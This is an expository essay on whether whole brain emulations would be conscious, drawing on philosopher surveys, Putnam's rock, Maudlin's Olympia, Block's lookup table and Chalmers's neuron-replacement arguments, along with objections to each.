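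*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports on a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 percent of those invited. One question was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPeople, *Survey questions*), which concerns survival rather than consciousness. About 1,000 philosophers answered it, some because the software assigned it to them and others because they chose to answer extra questions. Of these, 54.2 percent accepted or leaned towards "death", 27.5 percent chose "survival", and 18.4 percent gave other answers.

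A philosopher could expect an upload to be fully conscious and still answer "death", on the grounds that it would be a new person, so the result doesn't show that most philosophers think an upload would be unconscious. Answers to another question in the survey suggest that many reason this way. When asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller out of new matter, 40.1 percent said the traveller would die. These philosophers presumably weren't worried that the rebuilt traveller would be unconscious, since it would be flesh and blood. The share answering "death" was 14 points higher for uploading. Doubts about digital consciousness may explain some of that difference, but not exactly the same people answered both questions.

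The same survey had a more direct question about consciousness, which was whether at least some members of various groups are conscious.

| Group | Accept or lean towards | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% |
| AI systems in 2020 | 3.4% | 82.4% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% |

The list did not include emulations, and a philosopher might think that a copied brain would be conscious but other AI systems would not. The figures for flies and worms also matter for emulation, because philosophers disagree about whether even a living fly is conscious. Many of them would therefore be unsure whether a perfect emulation of a fly had copied a conscious animal.

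Philosophers also disagree about what consciousness is. Functionalism gives the clearest reason to expect a faithful emulation to be conscious. It was the most popular view, but only 33 percent accepted or leaned towards it, compared with 22 percent for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical.

### Researchers on conscious machines

Consciousness researchers seem more open to the idea. *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 166 who had attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. A majority thought machines could be conscious. But respondents disagreed about basic matters, such as whether people can have experiences they can't think about or report. About 39 percent of respondents were graduate students, though opinions generally didn't vary with career stage.

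*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 researchers who had published in leading AI venues and 825 American adults. Both groups thought AI systems were unlikely to have subjective experience now, but more likely than not to have it by the end of the century. These answers are about AI systems in general, which need not resemble a brain.

The survey that comes closest to asking about emulation is much smaller. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, which kinds of computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median probability was 88 percent for brain simulations, including whole brain emulations, and 70 percent for machine learning systems such as language models. But when asked which kind of conscious system would come first,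 respondents gave median probabilities of 15 percent for a brain simulation and 50 percent for a machine learning system. Some pointed out that earlier brain simulation projects had failed to deliver what they promised, and that machine learning gets far more money.

The 88 percent figure concerns whether at least some brain simulations could be conscious in principle. This is a weaker claim than that a faithful emulation of a person would be conscious, so the figure shouldn't be read as the probability of that. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The choice of experts affects the results. The median estimate of the chance that someone would create a conscious computer system by 2040 was 50.5 percent among specialists in digital minds and 15 percent among the seven professional forecasters.

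## Whether a stored brain state could be conscious without being run

An emulation would be a file on a disk before it was first run and whenever somebody saved it and switched the computer off. None of the surveys asked whether it might be conscious while stored. The obvious answer is no, because nothing happens in a file, but the reasons functionalists give for this answer raise difficult questions about which running machines are conscious.

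### One small network in four forms

Take a network of three units, A, B and C, each either on (1) or off (0). At every step, all three update together:

- A is on if C was on.
- B is on if A was on.
- C is on if exactly one of A and B was on.

If only A is on, the state is 100. At the next step A turns off, because C was off, and B and C turn on, which gives 011. The network then passes through 101, 111, 110, 010 and 001 before returning to 100. The only state outside this loop is 000, in which every unit is off and stays off.

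A computer could hold this network in four forms. The table's last column gives the equivalent for a human brain, if each neuron needed only one bit and the model took a thousand steps per second.

| Form | What it holds | Three units | 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| File | One state | 3 bits | 11 gigabytes |
| Recording | The states of one run, in order | 21 bits for one loop | 11 terabytes per second |
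| Lookup table | Every possible state and the state that follows it | 8 rows | A number of rows with 26 billion digits |
| Program | The rules, the wiring and the current state | 3 rules and 3 bits | About half a petabyte, mostly wiring |

In practice, an emulation's file would contain the brain's wiring and the rules for updating its state, as well as the state itself. This makes no difference while the file is only stored, because a rule doesn't switch anything on or off until a machine applies it.

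A player that steps through the recording shows the same states as the program unless somebody interferes. Suppose somebody switches B off at step 2, changing the state from 011 to 001.

| Step | Recording | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 001 (B switched off) | 001 (B switched off) |
| 3 | 101 | 100 |
| 4 | 111 | 011 |
| 5 | 110 | 101 |

The file has no step 3, and the recording still shows 101 at that step. The program calculates 100 from 001. A machine that uses the lookup table also gets 100, because the table has a row for 001.

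### Why most functionalists say no

Functionalists define mental states by their causal roles. A file that isn't being run plays none of those roles, so on their view it has no mental states, however much it records about the person. Playing back a recording of successive brain states does produce the right sequence, but each state comes from the recording rather than being caused by the one before it.

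Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, says that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did without being a cognitive system. He argues that cognition requires at least the possibility of functioning in more than one way. A system that carries out a computation must therefore have the right counterfactual behaviour, meaning it would also have done the right thing from a different state or with a different input. Kanai and Ma include a similar condition in their definition of realizing a computation.

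The answer is less clear for an emulation that is paused between steps. Standard definitions of computation ignore how long each step takes. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) imagines a machine that takes one step every thousand years and spends the other 999 years in pieces, scattered far apart. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, a machine that runs it this way is conscious too. Maudlin finds this conclusion very odd but sees no way to turn the oddness into a rational objection. At one step per thousand years, an emulation whose steps each simulate one millisecond would need a million years to have one second of experience.

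For nearly all of that million years, the emulation would just be a file. So a functionalist can say that a file isn't conscious by itself, but should add that it can be one moment in a very slow conscious process. Campero and colleagues ask what happens if somebody pauses a computation for a thousand years in the middle of an experience. The experience might stretch across the gap, or there might be no experience during it. Asking the emulation afterwards wouldn't help, because its memories would be the same as if nobody had paused it.

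### Putnam's rock

Without the requirement about counterfactual behaviour, almost anything would count as a computer. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly claimed that his wall implements the word processor WordStar.

As Chalmers explains, Putnam's example was a machine that alternates between two states from 12:00 to 12:07. The same construction works for the three-unit network:

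1. Take a rock. It is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it slightly.
2. Call the range of states that the rock passes through from 12:00 to 12:01 r₁, the range for the next minute r₂, and so on.
3. Let r₁ stand for 100, r₂ for 011, r₃ for 101, and so on up to r₇, which stands for 001.
4. By 12:07 the network would be back at 100, so let r₈ stand for 100 as well. The rock then counts as being in state 100 whenever it is in r₁ or r₈.

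Under these labels, the rock goes through the network's states in the right order. With more labels it would go through the states of anybody's brain. If carrying out the right computation were enough for consciousness, every rock would then have every kind of mind. Putnam concluded that computational functionalism can't be the basis for a theory of mind.

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only a trace, the sequence of states in one particular run. If somebody had kicked the rock at 12:03, it might have gone into a state that has no label. And no state of the rock stands for 000, so nothing makes it true that the network would have stayed off if it had been off. One could also object that the labels are artificial, but Chalmers doesn't rely on this, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and artificial states.

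Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument by replacing the rock with an object that contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. When the dial is at 1, the clock's ticks stand for the seven states in the loop, over and over, and when it is at 2, every tick stands for 000. All eight of the network's transitions now hold reliably, including the one that never comes up, yet the object is hardly more likely than a rock to have a mind.

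Adding inputs and outputs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a program checks whether each number it receives is prime, then outputs zero regardless of the result. On the usual definition, a device that outputs zero without checking anything would implement this program, provided it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

These devices lack the separate parts that Chalmers requires. The network's state has three components, and each must correspond to its own region of the physical object, so that one can change while the others stay the same. Somebody can switch off B in the real network without changing A or C, but the clock has no separate part that corresponds to B. Rocks can't meet this condition for a brain's billions of neurons, because that would require billions of separate parts that influence one another in the right way.

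A system that merely records its own history can still satisfy Chalmers's definition, but it would have to be enormous. Suppose that each of three components keeps a full record of what all three contained at the previous step. Every possible history then leads to a different state, so someone can label the states to make the transitions match those of the computation. But the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5×10⁴⁷, times as long. Chalmers thinks that these systems shouldn't count as implementing the computation, and concedes that his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

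The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes the simpler objection that the labels supply the whole computation. The mapping just lists the computation's steps, so a list of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on would serve as well as a rock. That seems right for the three-unit network. Whoever writes the labels for r₁ to r₇ has to know the sequence already, and the list of labels is itself the recording of that sequence.

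Even an object that meets the requirements on its parts and counterfactual behaviour can carry out more than one computation, though this is a much less serious problem than a rock having every mind at once. Campero and colleagues describe a device that outputs five volts only when both of its inputs are five volts. If five volts means 1, the device computes "and", but if five volts means 0, it computes "or". Chalmers accepts that a single piece of hardware could have more than one mind for this kind of reason, whereas Oron Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the claim that the right computation is enough for a mind.

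### Maudlin's machine

The requirement that excludes rocks makes consciousness depend partly on what a system would have done in situations that never arose. Maudlin tries to show that this is unacceptable. Klein notes in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin doesn't need Putnam's argument for this, because he assumes that the right counterfactual conditions would exclude rocks.

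He starts from three claims that a computational functionalist would probably like to keep:

- Any machine that runs the right program is conscious while it does so.
- A machine that carries out only a trivial computation is not conscious.
- Whether a system is conscious during some period depends only on its physical activity in that period, so an inert object that has no effect on the system can't make a difference.

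Maudlin then describes a machine that can't satisfy all three. He builds it as follows:

1. Klara is a clockwork computer that runs a program for, say, a toothache. Her memory is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough means 1 and an empty one means 0. She visits the troughs in some order, and fills or empties some of them as she goes.
2. Maudlin rearranges the troughs to follow the order of one particular run. If Klara used the same trough twice, he puts a trough in both places and joins them with a pipe.
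3. He replaces Klara with a mechanical arm that travels along the row and fills or empties each trough exactly as she did in that run. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.
4. At each trough he adds a float and a copy of Klara, with a block of wood jammed in its gears. If the water level ever differs from the original run, the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes the block. That copy takes over from there and the arm stops.

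Maudlin calls the finished machine Olympia. Whatever the troughs contain at the start, Olympia does what Klara would have done, so it runs the program and should feel the toothache. But when the troughs start out as they did in the original run, no float moves and no copy of Klara starts, and an arm just travels along a row of troughs. The arm alone carries out only a trivial computation, so it feels nothing, and the motionless copies shouldn't change that. Olympia therefore both feels and doesn't feel a toothache, which is a contradiction.

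A similar case can be built with the three-unit network. Suppose the player for the recording has a sensor on each unit and a working copy of the network, which is switched off. If somebody switches B off at step 2, the sensor starts the copy, which continues from 001 to 100 just as the program would. Otherwise, the copy stays off. If the wire between the sensor and the copy is then cut, the player still shows the same states for the same reasons, but it has gone from running a program to replaying a recording.

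Maudlin makes the same point by imagining that the chains in Olympia rust. One day they become so weak that they would snap instead of pulling the blocks out. Nothing else about the machine changes that day, yet the toothache is supposed to stop. He also compares Olympia to a pinball table. Removing a few pins that the ball never touches changes neither the ball's path nor how a physicist would explain it, though a shot that would have hit those pins would now go differently.

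Maudlin applies the argument to brains as well. Suppose perfect recordings show every neuron in a person's brain firing in the same pattern on two occasions, but in between somebody cut a synapse that played no part in either. Maudlin thinks a computationalist must accept that the person might have been conscious the first time and not the second. This example is less persuasive than Olympia, because a functionalist could say that losing one idle synapse changes the brain's computation only very slightly, and so changes consciousness very slightly if at all. In Olympia, the chains connect the arm to everything that makes it more than a replay, so disconnecting them changes the computation much more.

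Anaesthetics provide some indirect support for Maudlin. Campero and colleagues cite Klein's point that these drugs presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have happened, not by affecting neurons that weren't going to fire anyway.

### Ways out

One response is to give up the claim that only activity matters. Chalmers leans toward this response in a footnote, pointing out that counterfactual links are part of what a computation is, but he says Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment and doesn't attempt one. Under integrated information theory, inactive parts of a system can also contribute to consciousness.

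This is less strange than it sounds, because an inactive part can still affect what happens next. In the state 100, A goes off at the next step because C is off. Many neurons in a brain also affect others by staying silent. Even in Olympia, the arm keeps moving partly because no copy of Klara has started and stopped it. But if somebody cut all the chains, the arm would move exactly as before, whereas a network that lost C would behave differently. Anyone who gives this answer still has to accept that a rusty chain can end a toothache, even when the arm's movement doesn't change.

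Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, tries to keep the link between consciousness and activity. He argues that a computation's activity depends entirely on changes in the material that carries it out, so idle extra machinery isn't needed. Bartlett (2012), in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience*, argues that Klein's attempt fails.

*Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations a machine actually performs. If that is right, Klara and Olympia could have the same program on paper but perform different computations. On an email list, Brent Meeker objected that Maudlin's argument needs a world that obeys classical physics, since in a quantum world the alternatives always have some probability of happening. That may be true, but it would be surprising if whether a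 machine had a toothache depended on the tiny chance that a float might move by itself.

Others use Maudlin's point to revive the objection about rocks. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, grants that a rock may not implement a whole automaton, but argues that over a limited time any open physical system implements the trace of one run. If unused alternatives make no difference to experience, the rock should have whatever experience the automaton would have had in that run. Functionalists can avoid this conclusion by requiring the right counterfactuals, but then they have to explain Olympia.

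The most promising solution is to require that each state produce the next. When the program runs, 101 follows 011 because of which units were on in 011. In the player, 101 comes next whatever the units are doing, and the same is true of the rock under Putnam's labels and of Olympia's arm. Maudlin ends up close to this position. He says that his argument doesn't rule out consciousness in a brain made of silicon or water pipes, and that the causal connections in it have to be active as well as available. An ordinary emulation computes each state from the last, so its sequence of states would meet that condition, though some critics want the hardware itself to have the right causal structure.

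Accepting this means giving up the idea that the program alone settles whether a machine is conscious, but it gives no reason to think that a stored file is conscious. People who disagree about whether consciousness depends on counterfactual behaviour or on activity can agree that a file on a disk has neither.

### A table instead of a mind

The lookup table for the three-unit network passes the test that the recording fails, because it gives the right next state after any change to the units. Telling the table apart from the program requires changing the connections between units. Cutting the link from C to A in a real network leaves A permanently off after the next step, while B and C still update by their rules. The table has no link to cut, because the machine reads all three values from one row.

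Tables also grow very quickly. For 300 on/off units, about as many as the worm has neurons, the program would need only 300 rules, but the table would need a row for each of the 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2×10⁹⁰ rows. The observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a table with one atom per row would take the atoms of about 20 billion universes.

The best-known argument about tables comes from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a team that lists every conversation a person could type in an hour in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, the team writes what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge types another, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three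 sentences, and so on.

This machine would give sensible replies for an hour, whatever the judge said. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every joke it makes in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. He adds that the machine would be just as stupid if its list had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmer to copy from, because looking up an entry is too simple a process to count as thinking.

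Block's rough figures give 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, so the list would have about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. He replies to the objection about size that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly. But the list is so long that nobody will ever have to decide whether a real machine is Block's table. Any physical system that could keep up a varied conversation for long would have to work out most of its replies.

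*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes the verdict, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block anticipated one objection of this kind, that the machine couldn't discuss the latest news, and answered that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, yet may still be intelligent.

Block was writing about intelligence, so extending his argument to consciousness takes a further step. Most functionalists would find it a small one, because they think the internal process matters and would not want to call a list conscious. Chalmers admits that if minds were automata with inputs and outputs but no separate parts, a giant lookup table might have to count as conscious, and he gives this as another reason to require the parts.

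If the table's builders worked out Aunt Bertha's replies by running an emulation of her through every conversation, a functionalist would expect that process to produce a vast number of experiences, but the finished table would add none. Similarly, an emulation may well have been conscious while it was being recorded, so anyone who worries about cruelty to emulations should worry about making the recording rather than playing it back.

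Block doesn't endorse emulation either. Later in the same paper, he describes a robot whose computer holds a description of a person's neurons and calculates how they change. He suspects the robot wouldn't be thinking, though he says he gives only part of the argument for this.

### If patterns are enough

A few people draw the opposite conclusion and accept that consciousness doesn't need anything to run. In a 2009 post to an email list, Bruno Marchal said that arguments like Maudlin's show that consciousness isn't tied to physical activity. Marchal still holds that computation is enough for consciousness, but treats computations as mathematical objects, like numbers, and hopes to derive physics from them.

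The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar view from artificial intelligence. In *Existence as Ascription* (1999), he imagines an experimenter who builds a conscious program in a virtual world, along with a translating box for talking to it. The experimenter dies and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, but nobody alive knows that anyone is inside. Years later, somebody rebuilds the box from the experimenter's notes, and the program tells a long story about its life in the meantime. Moravec concludes that the program never needed an outside interpreter to have experiences, because it interpreted itself.

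Most functionalists would agree so far. Moravec then points out in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* that a simulation can run slowly, intermittently or even backwards, and can store its numbers in any format, as long as some way of decoding it exists. A decoder is a mapping from the states of a process to the states of a simulated world. Mathematically, a big enough lookup table can provide that mapping for any process, even "the idle passage of time". If no outsider has to use the decoder, or even know about it, every possible simulation is going on everywhere.

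This is Putnam's construction again, but Moravec accepts the result that Putnam took as a refutation. The weak point is the step from one undiscovered interpretation to all of them. While nobody was watching, the computer in the story was still working out each state from the last, and it would have responded if somebody had changed one of its bits. The mere passage of time does neither. The story shows that a computation doesn't need an observer, but it doesn't show that consciousness can exist without a computation.

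Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) dramatizes the idea that a brain state could be conscious without being run. A man runs a copy of his own brain and has computers around the world calculate its moments out of order. The copy counts to ten and notices nothing unusual. The man concludes that the computers weren't needed to hold the moments together. He reasons that the right states must already exist somewhere, spread through space and time like dust, and that each one fits into a sequence because of what it contains.

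The idea that a stored sequence of brain states could be conscious has some merit. If the seven states of the three-unit network are written on cards and shuffled, anyone who knows the network's rules can put them back in order, because the rules determine which state follows each one. Only 011 can follow 100, for example. Many physicists and philosophers also think of time as a dimension much like space. On that view, the whole history of a living brain is a fixed pattern in which nothing moves, yet the brain is conscious. It isn't obvious why a similar pattern on a shelf would not be conscious merely because it is spread out in space instead of time.

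The best answer is that each moment of a brain's history depends on the moments before it. If the brain had been different at noon, the laws of physics would have made it different a second later. But if somebody alters one of the cards that record those moments, the next card stays the same. Maudlin makes a similar point about a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which a brain's neurons are scattered across the universe, each with a cartridge that makes it fire at the correct moment. The firing pattern survives, but no neuron affects any other, so the scattered brain no longer runs the program.

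The copy's testimony in Egan's novel is also very weak evidence. When the copy reaches "ten", its brain state includes a memory of having said "nine", regardless of how that state was produced. A single file saved at that moment would contain the same memory. The computers would also normally have had to calculate the copy's earlier moments before its later ones, so an ordinary run may have taken place before anyone shuffled the results.

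Someone who still thinks that patterns suffice has to accept that, if any mapping will do, every possible experience exists, including every possible agony, and nothing anybody does can add or remove one. Moravec says it is "fine by me" that the argument leads to an infinity of worlds as real to their inhabitants as this one is to us.

Moravec also recognizes that if all universes are equally real, something more is needed to explain why the world carries on as usual, since a person's next moment is nonsense in far more of the possible patterns. In *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (1999), he suggests that people are most likely to find themselves in universes that take the least initial information to specify. That could be true, but it doesn't follow from all universes being equally real, and someone would have to explain why simpler universes should be more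 likely.

The view is also hard to act on. An anaesthetist gives a patient drugs to prevent pain, but on this view the anaesthetised brain counts as a brain in pain under some mapping, and so does the operating table under another. Scanning a brain to emulate a person would be unnecessary, and deleting the only file of that person would be no loss, because the pattern would exist anyway.

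## Whether a running emulation would be conscious: neuron replacement and its critics

Unlike a stored file, a running emulation computes each state from the previous one, but this doesn't settle whether it would be conscious. The best-known argument that it would be conscious is based on what would happen to a person's experience if electronic parts replaced their neurons one at a time.

### One neuron at a time

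Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines a silicon copy of his own brain, called Robot. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) Robot has one chip for each neuron, and each chip affects the others exactly as the neuron did. The argument that Robot would be conscious has seven steps:

1. Suppose that Robot is not conscious, although it has the same organisation as a conscious brain.
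2. A chip could take over from any single neuron by giving the same outputs in response to the same inputs.
3. Replacing the neurons one at a time therefore produces a series of systems, from the brain to Robot, that all behave in the same way.
4. Along the series, experience must vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay as it was.
5. It doesn't vanish suddenly, because then a single neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none.
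6. It doesn't fade, because then a system partway along would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experienced.
7. So experience stays as it was and Robot is conscious, which contradicts the first step.

Chalmers argues that if consciousness had a tipping point, it would fade quickly rather than vanish suddenly. Many physical systems do change drastically after a tiny change, which might seem to make sudden vanishing plausible, but he replies that even these systems pass through the values in between.

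Chalmers illustrates the problem with fading by describing Joe, a system halfway along the series, at a basketball game. Joe sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roaring crowd. But he still praises the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise, because his behaviour hasn't changed. Joe is wide awake and thinking clearly, unlike people falling asleep, whose behaviour and judgement change as their experience fades.

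Chalmers presents this as an argument about plausibility, not a proof. He accepts that fading and sudden vanishing are both conceivable, and argues only that they are unlikely in the actual world.

Chalmers later applied the argument to uploading. Tiny machines would attach themselves to neurons, learn how each one behaves and then take its place, perhaps sending the processing to a computer by radio. To finish within a year, they would have to replace about 2,700 neurons every second. He expects that if people saw their friends go through part of this process and still behave normally, they would soon stop doubting that the friends were conscious. That prediction is probably true, but it isn't evidence that the friends would be conscious.

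### Switching between two circuits

Robot might be conscious and still see blue where the original person saw red. The fading argument doesn't exclude this, because someone with shifted colours could still tell them apart and would be right about how vivid they were. Chalmers has a second argument for this case:

1. Suppose that the person sees red and Robot, in the same situation, sees blue.
2. Compare the systems with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 percent of the neurons replaced. Ten steps lead from red to blue, so at least one of them must be big enough to notice.
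3. The systems on either side of that step differ in only a tenth of the brain, which is neurons in one and chips in the other.
4. Give the first system a spare copy of that tenth, made of chips, and a switch that selects which version the rest of the brain uses.
5. Flipping the switch back and forth makes an apple look red, then blue, then red again.
6. The rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so the person stares at the apple and notices nothing.

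Chalmers calls this "dancing qualia" and finds it even harder to believe than fading qualia. He admits that the argument doesn't rule out differences too small to notice, such as between two very similar reds, or differences at the edge of vision that the subject isn't attending to. The switch also can't control too much of the brain, because if it replaced half, a critic could say that flipping it creates a new person with no earlier experience to compare.

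Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*, object that the argument equivocates. Whether or not they are right, the word "notice" can mean two things here. It can mean judging that something has changed, which the set-up prevents. It can also mean that the change makes a difference to what the subject feels, and whether it does is the question at issue.

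Chalmers remarks that someone could in principle build the switch and try it. The person would report no change, and Chalmers thinks this evidence would be hard to dispute. But the set-up guarantees that report, so the report would not be evidence either way.

He also warns that if experience depends on what a brain is made of, everyone's colours might already be dancing, since the molecules in a brain change constantly. A biological theorist can answer this worry by saying that experience depends on living neurons, and a neuron remains a living neuron as its molecules are replaced.

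### Whether the chip could exist

Some critics doubt that any chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers answers that his principle is conditional: *if* two systems have the same organisation, they have the same experiences. If silicon can't match a neuron, there is no silicon copy for the principle to apply to. The objection therefore doesn't refute the principle, but anyone who hopes for a conscious emulation still needs such a copy to be possible.

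A neuron does much more than pass on spikes. The forum post *Is the mind a program?* quotes a 2022 paper by the philosopher Rosa Cao on one molecule, ATP, which cells use as fuel. ATP also carries signals between astrocytes, the brain's support cells. It breaks down into adenosine, which quiets neurons and makes people sleepy. Neurons also make cyclic AMP from ATP, and cyclic AMP can, in less than a second, change how a neuron responds to its next input.

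A chip sitting among living neurons would have to absorb and release such substances at the right rates, or its neighbours would start to behave differently. Chips surrounded by other chips could exchange numbers instead. The hardest engineering therefore comes in the middle of the series, when the brain is part tissue and part silicon. An emulation made from a scan never passes through that stage, so a failure to build good replacement neurons would not show that emulation is impossible. It also would not refute the thought experiment, which is about what would follow if the chips worked.

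### Being wrong about one's own experience

Chalmers quotes the philosopher John Searle's different account of the middle of the series, in which you go blind as chips replace more of your brain. You want to cry out that you can't see anything, but you hear your own voice say, outside your control, "I see a red object in front of me." On this account, Joe would know what was happening to him but be unable to say so.

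Chalmers replies that nothing in the brain could produce this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, which is to support thoughts about a basketball game. Unless thoughts can occur independently of the brain, Joe believes that his experience is vivid. That seems right, and it means that anyone who accepts that Joe's experience fades must also accept that he is mistaken about it, rather than aware of the fading and unable to say so.

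People can be badly mistaken about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports Ned Block's reply that it is natural to call Joe impaired too, because his ability to examine his own experience is failing completely. Chalmers can deny this only by counting a mind as healthy whenever its organisation is normal, which begs the question. Mogensen agrees that this part of the argument needs firmer support but wouldn't be surprised if somebody found it.

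Trusting Joe's reports raises a related problem. Anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious already believes that a system can have normal organisation and be wrong in everything it says about its experience. Chalmers can answer that Robot has no conscious subject who could be mistaken, while Joe is a conscious person, and conscious people are usually right about their own experience. But we know this from observing people whose brains are made entirely of neurons, so it may not hold for Joe.

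Mogensen also offers a way to reject the argument without accepting either fading or sudden vanishing. Suppose a sculptor replaces a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time. At some point there is no definite answer to whether it is still a bronze, but it is never a bronze of somebody else. Suppose, similarly, that an experience is a particular pattern of *brain* activity. As chips replace neurons, it becomes unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity. Halfway along, there is no definite answer to whether Joe has the original, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, including the pale pink one that he would be wrong about.

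A natural test of this idea is to replace all the neurons that handle vision first. Joe's sight then seems definitely gone while his hearing remains, so he would be wrong after all. To avoid this, Mogensen also assumes that activity in one part of the brain is conscious only because it belongs to a larger pattern. On that assumption, Joe's sight and hearing survive or disappear together.

Both assumptions are controversial, as Mogensen says. Chalmers doubts that there are borderline cases of consciousness, but Mogensen points out that evolution led from single cells to people in small steps, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. Surprisingly, the second assumption implies that silicon can support conscious vision as long as enough of the rest of the brain is alive. If Joe's brain still counts as a brain once chips have replaced all his visual neurons, he sees as vividly as ever. Accepting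 this role for silicon is a large concession for a biological theorist. Still, Mogensen's position is consistent, so someone can deny that Robot is conscious without believing that Joe is massively mistaken.

### From chips to software

Robot has 86 billion chips that act on one another directly. An emulation would more likely run on ordinary computers, which would store each neuron as a set of numbers in memory and use shared processors to update them.

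Chalmers extends the series to cover such machines. First, a tiny person replaces each neuron, follows its rule and signals to the others. Then each person takes over more neurons, keeping written records of their states, until one person is doing everything. If the marks on paper still influence one another in the right pattern, the same argument suggests that the whole system is conscious, though the person doing the work need not share its experiences. At one second for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, that person would take about three million years to compute one step of the model. Chalmers acknowledges that nobody could switch such a slow circuit in and out of a living brain, and suggests comparing it with a slowed-down version of the original.

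This extension is less secure than the original argument because doubling up changes how the parts are connected, while swapping a neuron for a chip changes what a part is made of. In a wired version of the three-unit network, C acts on A through a link. In a computer, a processor reads the number for C and writes the number for A. Altering C still alters A at the next step, and Chalmers thinks consciousness depends on this kind of relation. According to integrated information theory, it depends instead on the physical connections in the hardware.

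A functionalist can use the fading argument here too. If one computer can't be conscious, experience must fade or vanish somewhere in the process of doubling up, while the system keeps making the same judgements about its experience. But a critic who thinks Joe could be mistaken about his experience will think this system could be too.

### Three claims

*From cacophony to hierarchy*, the September 2026 framework paper, separates three claims on which the case for consciousness in software rests:

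1. A computer could in principle calculate the brain's relevant dynamics.
2. A computer that somebody could actually build could do so.
3. The simulation would preserve whatever organisation mental states depend on.

Chalmers assumes the first claim and argues for the third. His argument has little bearing on the second, because a thought experiment has no hardware limits.

In *The Myth of Mind Uploading*, Piccinini (2021) argues that uploading requires three assumptions. The first, that people can build realistic simulations of human brains, combines the claims about computability and practicality. The second, that these simulations would have conscious minds like the originals, corresponds to the claim about preservation. He considers both implausible. He considers the third assumption, that the original person would survive as the simulation, false, but it concerns identity rather than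 consciousness.

Piccinini also identified a common mistake in arguments for the first claim. According to the Church–Turing thesis, an idealised computer can calculate anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. Some people conclude from this that a computer can do whatever a brain does. Piccinini calls this inference the "Church–Turing fallacy", because the thesis doesn't imply that brains follow such procedures. The conclusion requires a stronger, physical thesis, that a computer can simulate any physical system to any desired accuracy.

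The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that consciousness depends on physics that no computer can calculate. The proposed mechanism involves quantum states in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Max Tegmark, another physicist, calculated that such states would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, while neural activity takes at least a thousandth of a second, ten billion times longer. Other researchers dispute the calculation, and some report quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature, though these reports are also contested.

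A second possible exception is a neural network whose connections have exact, continuously varying strengths, which Hava Siegelmann argued could compute things an ordinary computer can't. Real synapses are probably too imprecise for this, and Bekenstein's limit rules out strengths with infinitely many digits. The first claim is therefore probably true, and the second is more doubtful.

### Running on Earth in real time

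*Is the mind a program?* distinguishes a theoretical version of computational functionalism from a practical version, and a person can accept the first but reject the second. The theoretical version says that a simulation of a brain would be conscious if it were accurate enough, however much accuracy that takes. The practical version concerns a simulation that leaves out the fine detail, fits on a computer on Earth and runs as fast as the brain. It says that this simulation would have the same conscious experience as the brain.

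A brain contains about 10²⁵ molecules, and molecular simulations usually advance by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) at each step. Updating every molecule once per step would take 10⁴⁰ updates for each second of the brain's time. Even a computer a billion times faster than any that exists would be far too slow to do this in real time.

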